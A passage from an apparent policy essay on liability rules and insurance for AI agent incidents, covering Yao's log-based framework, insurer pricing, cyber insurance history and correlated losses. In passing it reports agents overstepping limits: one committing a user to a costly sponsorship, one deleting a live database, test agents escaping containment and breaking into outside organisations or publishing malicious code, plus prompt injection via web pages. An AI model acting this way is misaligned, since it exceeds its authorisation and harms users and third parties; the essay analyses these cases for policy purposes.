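The rule on knowledge gives deployers a reason to avoid reading safety documentation and labs a reason to issue excessive warnings to shift liability to their customers. Courts could address the first problem by asking what a company of the deployer's size and expertise should have known, and the second by disregarding warnings too vague to act on. For example, a warning that an agent "may take unexpected actions" would not help PocketOS decide which access key to remove.

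The exception for wider benefits is harder to apply. Herbosch has in mind products such as self-driving cars, whose makers cannot charge everyone who benefits from safer roads. If those makers had to pay for every accident, they might build too few cars. A lab could make a similar argument about hacking tests, since the results help the public prepare for dangerous models. Herbosch would prefer society to pay part of the loss through subsidies or an insurance scheme, so that the victim does not bear it. But a lab can usually get most of the benefit of such a test on an isolated network, so there is little reason for taxpayers to pay for a containment failure.

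### The interaction-based framework

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have courts examine the agent's log and classify the specific step that caused the harm. They would ask four questions:

- Did a person give the agent an overall objective?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
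- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party?

In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

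The sponsorship was an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose methods the customer is generally not liable for. Liability could then fall on the company that built or supplied the agent without a spending limit or a confirmation step. Yao compares an agent that replaces the user's goal with a different one to an employee who abandons work for a private errand. In that case, the user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

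Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Developers would have to build in confirmation before high-risk actions, clear signs of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court could check for these features more easily than judge a model's training. It could also count missing or incomplete logs against the company that controlled them.

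Treating an AI agent like an errant employee could weaken users' incentive to limit its permissions. The further the agent strays from its task, the less its user owes, even if tighter permissions would have stopped it. A court might see the deletion at PocketOS as a means to finish the task or as a complete departure from it, but PocketOS could have prevented it in either case with a narrower access key. Yao allows for a user's share of fault when the user knowingly grants broad autonomy, and courts should apply that to careless permissions, whatever the agent was trying to do.

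Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that people may start approving confirmations without reading them. An outside victim would also have to wait while a lab and a deployer argued over a log that only they had. The framework would work better for dividing the loss after the victim has been paid under joint liability.

### Shared residual liability among labs

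Labs could also share losses that the responsible company cannot pay or that nobody can trace to one lab. They understand one another's technology better than most outsiders do, and sharing losses would give them a reason to agree on testing standards and report dangerous practices.

Courts have similarly divided damages by market share when several manufacturers sold a harmful product and nobody could tell whose had injured the victim. Shavell explains that each company's share should equal the probability that it caused the harm. Suppose one of two labs' models caused a $20 million attack, and the annual probability of such an attack is 1% for the first lab's models and 3% for the second's. The first lab should pay $5 million and the second $15 million. Each lab's expected payments then equal the expected harm from its own models, which is $200,000 a year for the first and $600,000 for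 the second.

If the labs had equal market shares and split the bill on that basis, each would pay $10 million. The safer lab would subsidise the riskier one, and neither would gain much by improving its safety. Nobody can yet measure these probabilities well enough to divide the bill better. Shared liability is therefore safest as a last resort, after the responsible lab has paid all it can. Even then, it could burden small labs or discourage new ones, and existing labs might use joint standards to keep competitors out.

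### Protection for certified firms

Lawmakers could protect a company from lawsuits if an independent body certified its safety practices. Companies would then know what the law requires, which matters because standards for containing agents are still forming. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that slight uncertainty about a legal standard tends to make companies take too much care, while great uncertainty can make them take too little.

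A certified company may do no more than the standard requires. Suppose a lab could get a certificate by spending $100,000 on measures that reduced the risk from 3% to 2.5% when the deployer was also careful. With full immunity, it would not spend the additional $150,000 needed to reduce the risk to 1%, so the total yearly cost would be $720,000 instead of $570,000. An adequate standard could also become too weak within months.

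A certificate would be less risky if it created only a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. A lab that ignored a warning would then lose its protection. This would have mattered for OpenAI, given its response to the June alert. An annual audit could have confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring tool, but not that people would act on its alerts.

### Companies that cannot pay

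A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Suppose the deployer in the example has only $1 million. Being careless would cost it at most 2% of that, or $20,000 a year, so it would not spend $120,000 on care under a negligence rule. Any deployer with less than $6 million would make the same choice. Shavell adds that such companies have less reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium would pay to protect victims rather than the company.

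Weil and colleagues point out that the users of an AI system may also be judgment-proof. The man in the gym booking case could hardly have covered the losses from a $20 million break-in.

Joint liability helps by giving the lab a financial interest in the deployer's behaviour. If the deployer can pay only $1 million, even a careful lab must pay the other $19 million after an incident. Getting the deployer to take care would cut the annual probability of an incident from 2% to 1%, saving the lab $190,000 a year on average. The lab could pay the $120,000 cost of the deployer's precautions itself and still save $70,000, or it could refuse to supply the deployer. Lawmakers could also require deployers to hold a minimum level of assets or insurance.

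### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer usually cannot watch how people use it, restore safeguards they have removed, or switch it off. The developer may also be anonymous, bankrupt or in a country whose courts will not enforce a foreign judgment. Axios raises the case of a company whose agent, built on an open model in the cloud, harms another business. If the victim cannot recover damages from the developer, it can seek them only from the deployer and the host.

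Liability can still influence the choice of model. A deployer that knows it will bear the whole loss has a reason to prefer a model whose developer tests it well and can share the cost of an incident. But deployers with few assets would have no such reason, and they may be the most attracted to a free model.

The case for host duties is stronger here. Suppose the deployer takes care but the developer does not, leaving a 3% risk. If the host's monitoring again halves that risk, it prevents $300,000 of expected loss a year, twice its cost, even with a single deployer. Host monitoring does not help when someone runs the model on private hardware. Its benefit is also not a good reason to hold a model repository liable for every download, since open models have defensive uses too, as Hugging Face's own investigation showed.

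### Undetected incidents and the fear of lawsuits

A company that expects to escape detection has less reason to take care. Under the negligence rule, the careless lab in the example expects to pay $600,000 a year if victims always trace the harm to it. If they trace it less than about 42% of the time, the lab expects to pay less than the $250,000 that care would cost. The deployer's threshold is 30%. Small losses also weaken the incentive to take care, because a victim will not spend $200,000 on a lawsuit to recover $100,000.

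Economists' usual solution is to increase damages to match. If a company pays in only a fraction *q* of the cases where it should, the award should be

damages = harm ÷ *q*.

If victims can trace only one incident in four to its source, multiplying damages by four would turn a $20 million loss into an $80 million award. Shavell would reserve this increase for harm that is likely to escape notice, such as illegal dumping at night. It would be more appropriate for a lab that hid an intrusion than for one that admitted it.

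Even ordinary damages can discourage openness. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. If a lab thinks a victim has a one-in-four chance of finding out, admitting that it caused a $20 million loss costs it $20 million, while staying silent costs $5 million on average. An award for concealment would have to exceed $80 million for disclosure to be less expensive than silence.

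OpenAI's experience gives other labs some reason to worry about admitting responsibility. After it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, state officials demanded its records and a non-profit sued it. California also sued on 16 November 2026, according to Blycha and colleagues. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. But Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the FBI, so silence might only have delayed these cases and made OpenAI look worse.

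Lawmakers could stop companies from benefiting by hiding incidents while still holding them liable for the harm. They could require prompt notice to victims, fine companies that conceal incidents, and bar courts from treating notice as an admission of fault. California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but a report to the state does not necessarily reach the victim. A lab should pay ordinary damages if it gives prompt notice and higher damages if it hides an incident or destroys its logs. Labs would still have some reason not to search their records too closely, so the law would also need to require them to look for incidents.

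## Whether insurers can make firms contain and monitor agents

Liability gives a lab or deployer an incentive to contain its agents, but liability insurance moves much of the cost to an insurer. The strength of the remaining incentive depends on whether the insurer charges careless customers more, sets conditions on its cover or checks what customers do.

### Moral hazard and the net regulatory effect

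In his 2025 article, Trout weighs moral hazard, the tendency of customers to take less care once they are insured, against insurers' efforts to prevent losses, such as inspecting customers and demanding precautions. If those efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes, insurance has what he calls a net regulatory effect. His baseline is the care the same firms would take without insurance, not an ideal level of care. Trout works for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents, so he has an interest in concluding that insurance makes firms more careful, though his article also collects many cases in which insurers failed.

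Suppose a deployer's agent has a 4% chance each year of destroying data worth $2 million. Having a person approve every deletion would cost $30,000 a year and halve the risk. An uninsured deployer would pay for the approvals, because they reduce its expected losses by $40,000 a year. Now suppose it buys a policy with a $250,000 retention for $120,000 a year. The approvals would then save the deployer only $5,000 a year on average, because the insurer pays any loss above the retention, so the deployer would drop them.

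The insurer can undo this with a discount. The approvals would cut its expected claims from $70,000 to $35,000. If it takes $30,000 off the premium in return for the approvals, the insurer and the firm each gain $5,000 a year.

That only restores the care that insurance had removed. Insurance has a net regulatory effect only if it makes the deployer more careful than it was before it had any. This could happen if the deployer had underestimated the risk. A deployer that put the danger at 1% instead of 4% would expect the approvals to save just $10,000 and would not pay for them for that alone, but it would pay for them to get a $30,000 discount. It would be hard to get this deployer to buy the policy, though, because it would think $120,000 far too much. Trout notes that overconfident companies buy less insurance than they should.

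Evidence is mixed on whether other kinds of insurance reduce risk. Trout cites strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, but also an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase it, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to make them rarer.

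### Insurers' tools

Most of the tools that Trout lists have an obvious use with agents:

- A retention of $250,000 on each loss gives the deployer some reason to keep powerful access keys away from an agent that could delete live data.
- A risk-based premium costs less for a customer with better containment, such as one whose agent runs in a sandbox with no internet connection.
- A condition makes cover depend on a precaution. Many cyber insurers already require multi-factor authentication, and they could also require a person's approval for irreversible actions.
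- An audit checks whether the precaution works. An auditor who tried to reach the internet from the test environment that Irregular supplied to Anthropic would have found the open connection.
- An insurer can refuse to pay if the logs reveal that the deployer had switched off monitoring it had promised to run.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are leading sceptics of regulation by insurance. According to Trout, they argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that a retention is simply an absence of insurance, not a way of managing it. Trout replies that even a small retention can change behaviour more than its size suggests. In the example, though, the retention preserved only an eighth of the deployer's incentive.

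Refusing to pay a claim is a crude way to make firms contain their agents, because the refusal comes after the harm and, under a liability policy, may leave an outside victim with nothing if the deployer can't pay. The insurer's other tools work before an incident, but only if the insurer can tell a well-contained agent from a badly contained one.

### Pricing from tests

Because past claims are a poor guide to what agents will do next, Trout and colleagues would test each customer's own agent and put the results into a formula:

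premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident. An insurer can estimate it from similar losses that involved no AI, and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent do damage. It can estimate probability from performance evaluations, which run the agent on realistic tasks and count its failures. Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent, for instance how many requests it sends to the model. The last three factors adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and the chance that one fault hits many customers at once.

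Suppose an agent damages data once in every million tasks, the customer runs 40,000 tasks a year, and an incident costs $500,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. The insurer sets the system factor at 1.5 because the agent can delete live data without approval, and leaves the other two factors at 1. This raises the figure to $30,000, and a margin of 20% of the premium brings the premium to $37,500. If the customer adds an approval step and the system factor falls to 0.8, the premium drops to $20,000.

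Probability is the hardest term to measure, because serious failures are rare. Testers who see no failure in 10,000 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would mean up to 12 incidents a year for this customer, while the true rate implies one every 25 years. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million runs without a failure. Anthropic's review found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, so a test of only a few thousand runs would probably have found none.

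Severity is easier to assess because it depends largely on the agent's permissions, which an insurer can inspect. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, and whether the people in charge know the "rule of two". The rule allows an agent at most two of three powers: handling untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. A malicious web page might still mislead such an agent, but the agent could not then both read private data and send it out.

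### Pricing from action logs

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose basing insurance prices on traces, the logs of an agent's tool calls and messages. Their unit of risk is an episode, which combines one customer, one task and one trace. The same delete command is harmless in a test folder and ruinous in a bank's payment system, so they argue that an insurer cannot price a model without knowing where it is used.

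Their software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on five features: how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. Irreversibility multiplies the other four, so merely reading a file scores nothing. The score for the whole trace combines the average action with the most dangerous ones. Fixed rules turn that score and the value of the customer's assets into an expected claim:

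expected claim = *p* × *v* × (1 − *r*) × the average of the smaller of (*S* − *D*) and *C*.

*p* is the probability of a loss, *v* reflects how far the agent's actions explain the loss, and *r* is the share the customer agrees to bear. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the retention and *C* is the limit. A loss below the retention counts as zero. The premium also includes a margin and a charge based on the average claim in the worst 5% of cases.

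The researchers tried this on 25,000 simulated episodes involving four kinds of customer. An insurer that knew only which AI product a customer used misjudged the expected claim by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for one that also knew the customer and the trace. With a single price for everyone, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. In the simulation, low-risk customers then left and the price rose for those who stayed.

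Accurate prices alone did not prevent losses, so the system had a second step that triggered human review or a sandbox whenever intervening was expected to save more in claims than it cost. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, this step cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It reviewed 18.8% of episodes, while a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51.3% to give about the same protection.

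These results are better evidence about the design than about real premiums. The researchers' own rules generated the "true" losses from the same features that the pricing method uses, so the error was likely to be small. They also assumed how much human review would help, since nobody stopped a live agent. An expert accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but the dollar amounts came from 31 public cases rather than insurers' claims. In a separate check on 5,000 traces, the score was only a modest guide to danger. Given one bad run and one good one, it ranked the bad one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues present the work as a way to compare policies, not as a source of final rates.

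They also limit it to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of similar tasks. PocketOS's coding agent could qualify, but an unreleased model being tested on finding new ways of hacking could not, because nothing comparable has happened before.

### Telemetry and audits

Any assessment goes out of date once the customer changes its agent. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to begin with frequent audits and later rely more on telemetry, data that a lab or cloud host would send them automatically. The data might include:

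- which model the customer runs, and whether it has left the lab's content filter on
- how often the lab's safeguards block its requests
- how often it replaces its access keys
- which tools the agent uses, and how often it moves money, runs code or writes to outside systems
- whether the agent really stops for human approval where it should.

Car insurers already collect driving data in a similar way. In the PocketOS case, telemetry from Anthropic might have shown an agent acting without approvals, but not a stray access key that could delete the live database. Railway, the host, had designed that key, so an insurer would have needed Railway's data as well.

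AIUC launched an audit standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. To be certified, a company must reach set scores in tests that assessors repeat every quarter, and AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires testing but sets no pass mark, and it is probably revised about every five years. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that three of them work for AIUC.

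AIUC-1 covers companies that build or deploy agents for business use. It has no controls for the labs and cloud hosts that supply those companies. An auditor using it might have caught the access key at PocketOS, but the standard was not written for test environments like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers will want honest audits because they pay when an audited agent fails. That is an advantage over an auditor with nothing at stake. But insurers also compete for customers, who may prefer a standard they can easily pass. Trout himself asks, in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, whether outside verification will "devolve into box-ticking exercises". Comparing incidents at certified companies with those at similar uncertified companies would test this, but no such comparison appears to be public.

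This monitoring puts privacy at risk because a trace can contain customer records, source code and passwords. An insurer that stored traces from thousands of companies would be an attractive target for hackers, and a court might order it to hand them over in a lawsuit. Investigating why a model acted as it did can also require access to its internal workings, which could expose a lab's trade secrets.

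Trout and colleagues propose that labs report their models' output only as anonymised totals. They also propose lower prices for customers who give testers deeper access. Totals protect privacy but can hide the one action that matters, since a count of 2,000 database commands doesn't show that one of them deleted everything. A reasonable compromise would be for the deployer to keep full logs that nobody can secretly alter, and for the insurer to see them only after a loss.

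### Evidence after a loss

Logs let an insurer compare what an agent did with what the customer said it could do. Without them, Trout and colleagues point out, the person deciding the claim has little more than the customer's account. Even good logs have gaps. For example, if hidden instructions on a web page misled the agent, the page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looks.

Insurers could use the same evidence to learn which safeguards work, but lawyers sometimes make this harder. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how cyber insurers supply lawyers to oversee breach investigations. Those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the information in court. Insurers' claims files then lack the facts insurers most need to set conditions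 and prices.

People who otherwise disagree about insurance accept this point. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff describing how insurers' lawyers buried damaging information, which reduced a client's liability but increased the risk of harm. Trout and colleagues warn that AI companies could do the same.

The temptation depends on the kind of insurance. If a liability insurer covered OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in, a frank report about missed alerts could increase what the insurer has to pay. An insurer that had paid for Hugging Face's clean-up under first-party cover would want that report, because it would help recover the money from OpenAI by subrogation. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report before they settle a major claim. That is easy enough with first-party cover, but a liability insurer would be asking its own customer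 to write evidence for the other side. Lawmakers could keep such reports out of court, but victims would then find it harder to prove negligence.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and both sides cite it. Trout and colleagues compare loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) at the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States. The quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. They conclude that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such differences, and that careful selection of customers, required controls and security advice also reduced claims.

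The figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed. A quarter of 20 groups is only five, and the groups are ranked by loss ratio itself, so there would be a gap even if luck decided who had a bad year. Prices also affect the ratio. An insurer with $10 million of claims has a loss ratio of 50% if it charges $20 million and 40% if it charges $25 million, though its customers suffer the same losses. An insurer that turns away companies without backups will also pay fewer claims, but unless those companies improve their security to get cover, they are as vulnerable as before and someone other than that insurer bears their losses.

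A German survey has the same weakness. Trout and colleagues take it from a 2025 report by Allianz, which sells cyber insurance. Losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. Insurers may have made their customers safer, but the gap could also arise because careful companies are probably more likely to buy insurance and insurers reject some of the worst applicants. Price rises after the ransomware surge may also have led some risky firms to go without insurance. A better test would compare similar companies, some of which face a new insurance requirement before others, and count break-ins instead of claims.

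Discounts are more direct evidence that some insurers reward security. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off premiums for excellent protection, including multi-factor authentication and reliable backups. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. In the earlier example, a 25% discount on the $120,000 premium was just enough to make human approvals worthwhile, but a 10% discount would have been too small.

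Moral hazard may also be weaker in cyber insurance than the simple theory suggests. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach. The company bears the rest, so it still has most of its reason to be careful. But because the insurer pays only part of the loss, it also has less to gain from preventing the breach.

### The sceptics' case

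Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers have tried for more than two decades to reduce their customers' exposure and have largely failed. For most of that time, companies had to report few incidents other than breaches of personal data and kept the rest private, so insurers never learned how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

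Insurers also struggled to judge a customer's security. Most relied on long questionnaires, which miss how a company has set up its safeguards. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if one forgotten administrator account lacks it. Closer inspection would catch that, but it annoys customers, who can go to a less demanding insurer. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that spent money on security often saved little on its premium.

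Schwarcz and Wolff expect agents to be harder still, because agents do more varied work, many of their failures go unseen, and experts agree less about which safeguards work. Insurers might then use early legal advice and symbolic precautions to help customers avoid liability without making anyone safer. Abraham and Schwarcz made a broader version of this argument in 2022. As Trout summarises it, insurers fail to coordinate, underprice risks to win market share, and sometimes encourage box-ticking or hiding information.

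Insurers have had at least one striking success, though. Trout and colleagues describe how American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled confidential claims, worked out what was killing patients and published better practices. Insurers gave discounts of 15% to 25% to doctors who followed those practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts give the project much of the credit. But anaesthetists do similar work everywhere, and their methods change slowly compared with AI.

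Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. If the premium rises with the scale of a company's operations, the company has a reason to run fewer agents, even if the insurer can't tell how carefully it runs them. That would reduce harm, but it gives the company no reason to restrict an access key.

On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case about cyber insurance. Agents differ from the systems cyber insurers dealt with, because good logs can record every command an agent gives and an insurer can see what its permissions allow. But this information helps little if insurers go back to questionnaires to keep customers happy. Schwarcz and Wolff favour mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, as in California's SB 53, and that would also help insurers. Even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses and that insurers may do well with frequent,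 visible accidents such as car crashes.

### Kenneally's 92%

Insurers might also demand the wrong safeguards. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's finding that standard cyber controls would not have helped in about 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally runs DLTASKOP, which aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if insurers decide their present methods don't work.

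Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them (92%), she found no standard preventive control that would plausibly have reduced the harm. In the other 28, existing controls would have helped in part. But the total covers every kind of AI incident, including invented legal citations, discrimination and harmful chatbot answers, which nobody would expect a software patch to stop. Kenneally also classified the incidents herself, using public reports that often leave out which safeguards a company had.

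The figure therefore doesn't measure how well containment works against agent cyber incidents. Her data end before the events at Hugging Face and PocketOS, where familiar precautions such as a closed network or a narrower access key would probably have helped. Insurers' usual checklist would have helped less. As Kenneally explains, multi-factor authentication establishes who is logging in and patches fix known flaws, but neither can establish that an AI's decision is "within authority". OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw, and PocketOS's agent had a valid key. Hinton's interview gives insurers good reason to add questions about permissions, isolation and approvals, but it doesn't justify giving up on prevention.

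### Large labs and small deployers

Insurers are likely to put most of their effort into their largest customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. A large lab could need such a policy, and an insurer with that much at stake could afford to send its own engineers. The insurer would have no claims history for a test like OpenAI's, but its engineers could check whether the test machines have a route to the internet and whether the staff who receive alerts have the authority to stop a test.

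A company the size of PocketOS is more likely to get a standard form and a questionnaire. Insurers could reach such companies more cheaply through hosts, for example by discounting premiums for every customer of a cloud platform that delays deletions by default. An insurer could then inspect the platform once instead of inspecting thousands of its users.

Insurers that exclude AI losses altogether have no reason to inspect what a customer's agent can delete, so they do not push firms to contain or monitor agents. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are now regulating AI by withdrawing cover instead of setting standards. State regulators have reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses.

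## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

An insurer can inspect every customer's agent, price each policy correctly, and still go bankrupt if a single fault makes all the agents fail together. Insurers call this accumulation, meaning that one cause produces many insured losses at once. Ordinary insurance works because most losses are largely independent. A fire in one shop does not make a fire in another city more likely, so an insurer with thousands of customers can predict its total claims fairly well without knowing who will make them.

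### A portfolio of 1,000 policies

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 cyber policies with a limit of $1 million each, and every customer has a 1% chance a year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. On average, ten customers claim and the insurer pays $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far claims typically stray from the average, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million.

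Claims would exceed $20 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers run agents on the same model, and only a fault in that model can cause a loss. The fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The insurer's average annual payout is still $10 million, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

| Cause of losses | Average yearly claims | Standard deviation | Chance of a $1 billion year |
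|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | $10 million | $3.1 million | Practically zero |
| One-tenth of each customer's risk is shared | $10 million | $31 million | 0.1% |
| All shared | $10 million | $99 million | 1% |

Even a small shared risk dominates the result, and selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Increasing the number of policies to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of losses from 31% of the average to 10% if the losses are independent, but if they have a single shared cause, it stays at about ten times the average.

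The insurer must also have enough money to pay for a very bad year. Suppose investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk. If losses are independent and the insurer has $20 million available, it can charge about $10,700 per policy, ignoring its expenses. If the losses share one cause, it needs $1 billion and must charge about $83,000, although each customer's average loss is still $10,000. Leung and colleagues conclude that few customers would pay a premium that reflected the largest correlated loss from a model failure.

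Reinsurance helps if the reinsurer's other business is unrelated to the loss. A hurricane damages one region, but a fault in a popular AI model could affect customers in every country and industry on the same day. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty.

### Shared causes

Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold more than 80% of the enterprise market for AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of cloud computing.

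Deployers also share tools. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that could have leaked customer data from any company using Salesforce's Agentforce agents. Researchers, not attackers, found most of the known flaws of this kind. Public software repositories can spread harm too. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a repository used by Python programmers, and the code reached 15 outside systems. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes all 15 were isolated test machines run by security companies. A package that ordinary developers relied on could have done much more damage.

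Agents can also trigger failures in one another even when they have no supplier in common. One agent might pass hidden malicious instructions to the next, or many agents might react to each other's actions, as trading algorithms do in a flash crash. So far, such failures have appeared only in experiments and as minor oddities, and none has caused catastrophic losses. Trout and colleagues guess that at most fifty people in the world study them full-time.

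They judge that accumulation from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions. Each lab runs several kinds of model, most application developers keep a rival lab's model as a backup, and labs fix flaws quickly. But nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on each lab or host, so the evidence for this judgement is limited.

Silent cover makes the exposure harder to measure. Hinton (2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*) reports that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, read insurers' filings and found that most insurers had taken no position on AI losses. An insurer that doesn't ask about AI can't count how many of its customers use the same model. It may also have to check other types of policy besides cyber. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube published a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven types of policy, and left insurers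 to fill in which policies would pay (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*).

### A lab's fault and a host's fault

A fault in a lab's model can affect deployers on many hosts. A flaw in Claude, for example, would reach deployers who use it through Amazon's cloud as well as those who get it directly from Anthropic. A host's fault is confined to that host's systems, but it can affect agents running on any model, as well as customers that don't use AI. Irregular's test environments, for example, were involved in incidents with models from both Anthropic and Meta.

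An outage at a lab or a host is fairly easy to recognise as a single event. Cyber insurers have modelled cloud outages for years, and a deployer with a working backup can switch suppliers. A change in a model's behaviour is harder to spot. If a new version deleted files more readily, companies might lose files over several weeks without knowing that their losses were connected. Switching to another model would prevent further deletions but not restore the lost files.

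The damage would also depend on how well each deployer contains its agent. If half of the 1,000 customers required a person to approve deletions, and those approvals worked, the insurer's worst year would cost $500 million instead of $1 billion. An insurer therefore has more reason to demand containment from a thousand customers that use the same model than from a thousand with unrelated risks. A host could achieve much the same result by delaying every customer's deletions, as Railway now does.

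Trout and colleagues also propose protections between companies, such as firewalls that stop malicious instructions from spreading and circuit breakers that slow or isolate agents when many behave strangely. No single deployer has enough reason to pay for these, but insurers might, since they would bear part of a widespread loss.

### Carve-outs for upstream models

An upstream carve-out excludes losses caused by a failure of the model supplier, such as an outage or a defect in the model. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now because the losses are correlated and no single deployer can control them. In the example, a carve-out would spare the insurer the year with $1 billion in losses.

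The deployer would bear the loss instead. Suppose a model fault costs a deployer $2 million. Its insurer would normally pay everything above the retention, but with a carve-out it would pay nothing. If the contract has the usual cap, which limits the lab's liability to the previous year's fees, and those fees were $300,000, the deployer can recover at most $300,000 from the lab and must bear at least $1.7 million itself.

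The carve-out gives the deployer a reason to narrow its agent's permissions and arrange a second supplier, but the deployer cannot retrain the model or inspect it properly. The lab can do both, but the carve-out does not increase what the lab pays. It also gives the insurer less reason to investigate the model or press the lab to fix it. Insurers have good reason to avoid a risk that the deployer cannot control, but that lack of control is also why the deployer needs insurance.

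Proving which layer failed can be hard. At PocketOS, the model, Cursor's software, the access key and Railway's deletion process may all have contributed. An investigator might have to run the same instructions on the model without Cursor's software, then check what other instructions and documents the agent had received. Even then, the model might not repeat its mistake.

Trout and colleagues call such a carve-out effectively unenforceable unless policies require suitable logs, and they expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full investigation. A deployer with poor records could be better off than one with good records, because the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Insurers that use carve-outs therefore need to make logging a condition of cover.

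### Sublimits and aggregation clauses

A sublimit leaves the customer with some cover. If each of the 1,000 policies paid at most $100,000 for a model supplier's failure, the insurer's worst year would cost $100 million, and customers would bear the other $900 million. The insurer would still receive the claims and could learn from them. Leung and colleagues expect explicit sublimits and exclusions for supplier failures to appear before more ambitious arrangements.

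An aggregation clause combines related losses under one policy into a single claim, with one retention and one limit. Suppose a software company's AI agent damages ten customers' records. The company's policy has a $50,000 retention and a $1 million limit for each claim, and a yearly maximum too high to affect the result.

| Loss per customer | Insurer pays on ten separate claims | Insurer pays on one combined claim |
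|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $3.5 million | $1 million |
| $60,000 | $100,000 | $550,000 |

Either side may therefore want to combine the claims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place, but that helps little when one bad dataset misleads agents in several countries over three months. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should specify what links the losses, for example whether similar errors from one dataset count as a single loss.

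An aggregation clause limits what one policyholder can claim, but it would not stop 1,000 policyholders from claiming $1 million each. To limit that total, an insurer would need sublimits, exclusions, fewer customers or someone else to share the loss.

### A mutual owned by labs

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues propose one through which the leading labs would insure each other against catastrophes. It is partly modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear companies own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which Dattani wrote with Trout and another colleague at AIUC, proposes a similar mutual that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research.

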